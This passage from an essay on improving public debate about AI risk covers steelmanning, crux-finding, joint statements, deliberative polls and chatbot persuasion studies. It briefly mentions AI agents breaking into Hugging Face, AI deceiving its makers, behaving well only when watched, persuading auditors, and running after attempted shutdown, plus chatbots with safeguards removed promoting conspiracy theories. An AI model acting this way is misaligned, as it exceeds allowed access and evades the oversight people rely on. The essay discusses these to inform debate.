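| Claims are specific enough to be wrong | On a date agreed in advance, a stranger could say whether the claim came true |
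| Listeners understand more | Before and after, listeners answer questions about what each side believes and why |

Someone can do well on these measures and still be mistaken. LeCun's forecast that language models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years meets the third one, whether or not it comes true.

None of the measures is based on how many people a speaker persuades. The organisers of the Toronto debate picked a winner by counting votes, but a speaker can win votes with a misleading comparison as well as with a good argument. People may legitimately want the public to worry more about AI, or less, but that is a different aim from improving debate and may call for different methods.

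Changes in average opinion are also a poor measure because they can hide how many people changed their minds, as they did in Toronto. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) adds that even when opinions converge, the overall figures don't show whether everyone moved a little towards the middle or some people switched sides.

### Stating the other side's case first

In 1960 the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport suggested that each party to a debate should begin by stating the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction. The economist Bryan Caplan later proposed a stricter version, the ideological Turing test, in which a person answers questions as if they held the opposing view and judges who do hold it try to pick out the impostor. Because the judges don't know who wrote each answer, they have no reason to approve a poor one out of politeness, as an opponent might.

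Asking people to summarise the other side's argument fairly is meant for those who have never heard a sound version of it, and helps distinguish them from people who have heard one and rejected it. Someone who thinks the worry is about conscious machines would fail this test, while Thorstad, who has rejected the argument, would pass easily. People who are concerned about AI risk can fail too if they treat sceptics as having a single view. A fair summary of LeCun's view would misdescribe Mitchell's, because he expects human-level AI fairly soon and she doesn't.

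Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project regularly summarised each other's views. They ended up with similar lists of the best arguments, but their estimates barely changed. This counts as a success if the goal is mutual understanding, but it suggests that such understanding may not lead to agreement. The project had no comparison group that skipped the summaries, so it is unclear how much the summaries contributed.

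### Searching for cruxes

Two people looking for cruxes each list the beliefs that, if false, would change their conclusion. They then compare lists, pick a belief that matters to both and that they disagree about, and discuss only that. The method is most useful with informed sceptics. For example, a sceptic might accept premise 1 of the AI risk argument but doubt premise 5, that people would fail to stop a dangerous system. More evidence of fast progress would not address that doubt.

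The method can also reveal that a stated reason was not the real one. If a sceptic says an AI able to deceive its makers would worry him, but he isn't worried when he sees one do it, something else explains his lack of concern. He may have a motive for dismissing the risk, but he may instead have several independent reasons and have mentioned only one.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change. Its *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* is unusually clear about where it disagrees most with its best-known opponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The main dispute is over whether AI will start improving itself within the next 2 to 10 years, and end up capable enough to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do. Readers can now focus on that question, though it might take ten years to settle.

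Having to wait for answers is a general problem with cruxes about AI. The most useful one in the 2023 project would remove only about 5 per cent of the disagreement by 2030. Some differences may also be too broad to reduce to a single testable belief. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their position and *AI 2027*, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

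### Joint statements by opponents

The same two groups nevertheless wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points of agreement. In July 2025, three of the eventual authors attended a two-day workshop where they tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

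On AI risk, both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure or government decisions. They also agree that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. The version in Asterisk also sets out their remaining disagreements.

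| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and probably only through gradual use in the real world |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Abilities increase very quickly | Other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, could slow progress |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to automation | Little about jobs, many of which people will still do better for at least 50 years |
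| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will help to manage its effects |

A statement like this is most likely to help people who adopt the opinions of their camp. Readers who trust Narayanan can accept that alignment is unsolved without feeling that they have joined the doomers. One commenter thanked the statement's authors for taking away expert disagreement as an excuse to abandon all caution. But nobody appears to have measured whether the statement changed what readers believe or understand.

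It does less well on specific claims. The authors say it is "possible" that AI will match or beat experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Nobody could prove that claim wrong, because something can be possible without ever happening. Their shared view that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 is a better forecast, because people can check it.

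Agreed wording can also hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI depends on a system's surroundings as well as the system itself, so no laboratory could build it alone, while their co-authors see today's models as early signs of it. The signatories also all expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, so they don't represent people who think it is mostly hype.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

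A deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, starts with a random sample of the public. By contrast, the audience in Toronto had bought tickets, and most readers of a joint statement already follow the subject. Organisers poll the sample, send balanced briefing materials, and bring people together to discuss proposals in small groups and question competing experts. Then they repeat the poll. Participants hear arguments they would not have looked for, which reduces Trammell's selection effect, and they hear them alongside people from other political camps.

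Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a poll of this kind on how AI chatbots should behave. In four countries, 1,545 people took part over a weekend in October 2023, and another 1,108 answered both surveys without deliberating. The table gives some of the participants' answers before and after deliberating.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
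|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Know what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| Can pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |

The participants learned something, though after a weekend of briefings most still couldn't pick an accurate description of how chatbots work. They became more positive about AI while learning more about its faults. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots copy biases from their training data rose by more than 11 points. Someone who looked only at the rise in optimism might call the event propaganda for Meta, which helped to run it, and would overlook what people had learned.

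The participants were not quite a random sample. About 39 per cent of the people invited took part, while 74 per cent of the comparison group completed the second survey, which took far less effort. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to changing their minds about them.

There is also some evidence that deliberation reduces political division. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, reanalysed four American deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's. On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That is a small change, but the party gap on AI risk seems to be growing.

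A citizens' assembly is smaller, lasts longer and writes its own proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one whose organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of the volunteers by a weighted draw. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, but the draw partly corrected for this. The 40 met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals.

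In the questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The five issues the assembly chose were the role of the state, education, work, traceability (which included labelling what humans create), and responsible practices. None of these addressed that concern, although the participants' general message did call for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. A group that sets its own agenda may spend four days on AI without examining any premise of the AI risk argument.

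More recent deliberative polls have not tested the argument either. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. A month later, 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents in a poll reported in the lab's *People Shaping AI*. They preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses if a person had to approve each action. That answer assumes people will stay in control, which is the point in dispute in premise 5.

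*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* recommends citizens' assemblies for judging what a society values and how much risk it is willing to bear. Forty citizens are well placed to say whether a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, but they have no special ability to work out whether a model is hiding its aims.

### Giving the objection together with the reply

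When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under its arguments for AI risk, readers became less worried. Older research on persuasion suggests this was partly because nobody answered the counterarguments. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of studies found that messages that raise objections are more persuasive than one-sided messages if they answer the objections, and less persuasive if they don't.

Answering objections also makes an argument's effect last. In a 1953 experiment, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played students a recorded argument that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. Some heard a one-sided version and others a version that dealt with opposing points. A week later, half of each group heard the opposite case. Among those students, the one-sided version lost nearly all its effect, while the two-sided version kept most of it.

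The psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination and called it inoculation. In the early 1960s he had people read a weak attack on something they took for granted, such as the value of brushing their teeth, together with a rebuttal. They then resisted stronger attacks better than people who had read only supporting arguments.

In debates on AI risk, inoculation is useful with listeners who stop at the first objection that comes to mind. A speaker who says "you may be thinking that we could switch it off, and here is what that assumes" keeps them listening for longer. But inoculation can protect false beliefs as well as true ones, and it can make people less willing to listen. Someone who has heard a weak version of the off-switch objection refuted may ignore LeCun's serious version, that engineers will make systems smarter only as they learn to control them. One remedy is for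 the speaker to ask an opponent to write the objection, and then answer that version.

### Values and trusted messengers

If people reject an argument because it threatens them, making them feel secure first might help. In self-affirmation experiments, participants write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them but is unrelated to the topic, such as family or friendship. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele found that people who did this were more open to evidence against their own view of capital punishment. Later experiments on political subjects, including some by Nyhan and Reifler, had mixed results. The method might suit AI researchers, because arguments about AI risk threaten their self-image most, but it is hard to imagine using it before an academic seminar.

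Appealing to a listener's values is more practical but riskier. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that framed their arguments around political values. The chatbots influenced participants' attitudes, apparently most among moderates who were open to other people's arguments. People with more extreme views sometimes held them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. The second finding comes from reading the conversations, so it is more a lead for further research than a result.

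Warnings about AI risk could also come from messengers the public trusts. In the Swiss questionnaire, 57 per cent trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly, 42 per cent trusted the Swiss authorities and 10 per cent trusted technology companies. The gap suggests that a warning from a professor would meet less suspicion than one from a chief executive, although trusting an institution to build AI is different from believing what it says about extinction. A trusted messenger would get the argument a hearing, which is all Krueger's standard requires, but listeners who accept the conclusion only because they like the speaker understand no more than before.

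### Conversations with AI systems

Unlike a speaker on a stage, a chatbot can answer each person's own objections for as long as they want to continue. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. After three rounds, belief had fallen by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. This is good evidence against the idea that people defend cherished beliefs whatever the evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to theories about events still in progress.

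But chatbots can also make people believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

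| Version of GPT-4o | People | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the theories or against them, so a participant who came away more convinced had learned which side the researchers had assigned to it and almost nothing about the theory. Participants did not notice the problem. With the safeguards removed, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them and found the chatbot making the case for them more collaborative, so listeners' satisfaction does not prove that a debate was good.

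When a second chatbot corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Telling the first chatbot to be accurate also removed most of its power to mislead, as the third row shows, but that safeguard would help less with AI risk. Most claims about chemtrails are false, whereas someone could argue for or against AI risk using only true statements, such as that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or that people contained them.

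AI systems can also persuade better than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the British policy issues and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. An AI system limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

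The advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information. That could help someone who has never heard the AI risk argument, because a chatbot can immediately show the long answer that takes a speaker 50 seconds. But few people could check everything the chatbot tells them. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbots made about a dozen checkable claims about the theory in each conversation.

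Telling people they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make them more careful. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for an immigration policy was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. A little over half the effect remained after five weeks. An explicit warning may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds. In one study, others also learned about that chatbot's particular motives.

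Motives are especially hard to judge on AI risk. A company that sells AI trained the chatbot, so concerned people may discount its reassurances and sceptics may take its warnings for marketing. Another difficulty, which doesn't arise with immigration, is that a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to tell people it was safe if premises 3 and 4 are true. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that such a system could persuade its auditors. So how far people can trust an AI system's answer about AI risk depends partly on what the true answer is. They can still examine its arguments, but they shouldn't treat its opinion as an independent expert's.

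It is safer to give AI systems jobs that both sides can check. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)*, participants in one study preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by people, and the final statements still represented minority views. A mediator like this could draft both the sceptic's case and the concerned person's, and each person could correct their own.

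In Hewitt and colleagues' main experiment, 4,088 Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six leading chatbots, which had no instructions to persuade them. The conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls had, which suggests that people were responding to information. But the gap between the parties did not shrink, perhaps because participants did not meet anyone from the other party during the experiment.

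### "Just switch it off", twice

In an invented conversation, Ruth is worried about AI and Colin is not. Colin says people would just switch off an AI system that misbehaved. Ruth sighs, says everyone thinks that before they have read anything, and tells him to look up instrumental convergence. Colin replies that a program doesn't want anything. She says that Yoshua Bengio disagrees and knows more about it than Colin does. Colin says AI companies love this kind of talk because it makes their products sound powerful. They stop there, with Ruth believing that he is in denial and Colin that she has joined a cult.

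Neither Ruth nor Colin could state the other's case, and neither said anything that could turn out to be wrong. Ruth also never found out what Colin meant. He might have been repeating something he had heard, or had a good objection to premise 5.

In the second version, Ruth answers Colin's first remark by asking who would switch the system off and what they would have noticed. Colin thinks about it and says that bad behaviour would show up in small ways first, while systems were still weak, and that engineers would deal with it then. Ruth repeats this back and adds that companies would want to fix such faults anyway, because nobody buys a machine that disobeys. Colin says that's nearly right, but he doesn't trust the companies and is counting on governments and angry customers instead.

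Ruth then argues that a system with a long task to finish has a reason to avoid interruption, even if it fears nothing, so it might behave well whenever it expects someone to be watching. She includes the best objection to her view, which is that nobody knows how often real systems would do this. Colin sums her up as believing that the machines are plotting. She corrects him, saying that her argument requires only a system that works towards a goal and a hospital that can't manage without it, not a plot. He tries again, and she accepts his summary.

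Their crux is now whether people will notice dangerous behaviour while they can still stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle this, since Colin points to the containment and Ruth to the delay before anyone understood what was happening. So they choose a possible future event that would be better evidence, which is an AI system running for a week after its developer has tried to shut it down. Colin gives this a 3 per cent chance of happening before the end of 2028, and Ruth gives it 15 per cent. They also write down how it would change their estimates of the chance that people permanently lose control of AI by 2100.

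| | Estimate now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | 1% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Ruth | 20% | 35% | 17% |

Neither has persuaded the other, and Ruth is still 20 times as worried as Colin. But Colin has said he will take the risk much more seriously if the event happens, and Ruth has agreed to worry a little less if it doesn't. Anyone listening would know which premise they disagree about.

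The second conversation takes perhaps 15 minutes and needs two willing people, so it would not fit into most televised debates. Ruth's opening question would fit, because it takes about five seconds and she can ask it even if Colin has no interest in cruxes.
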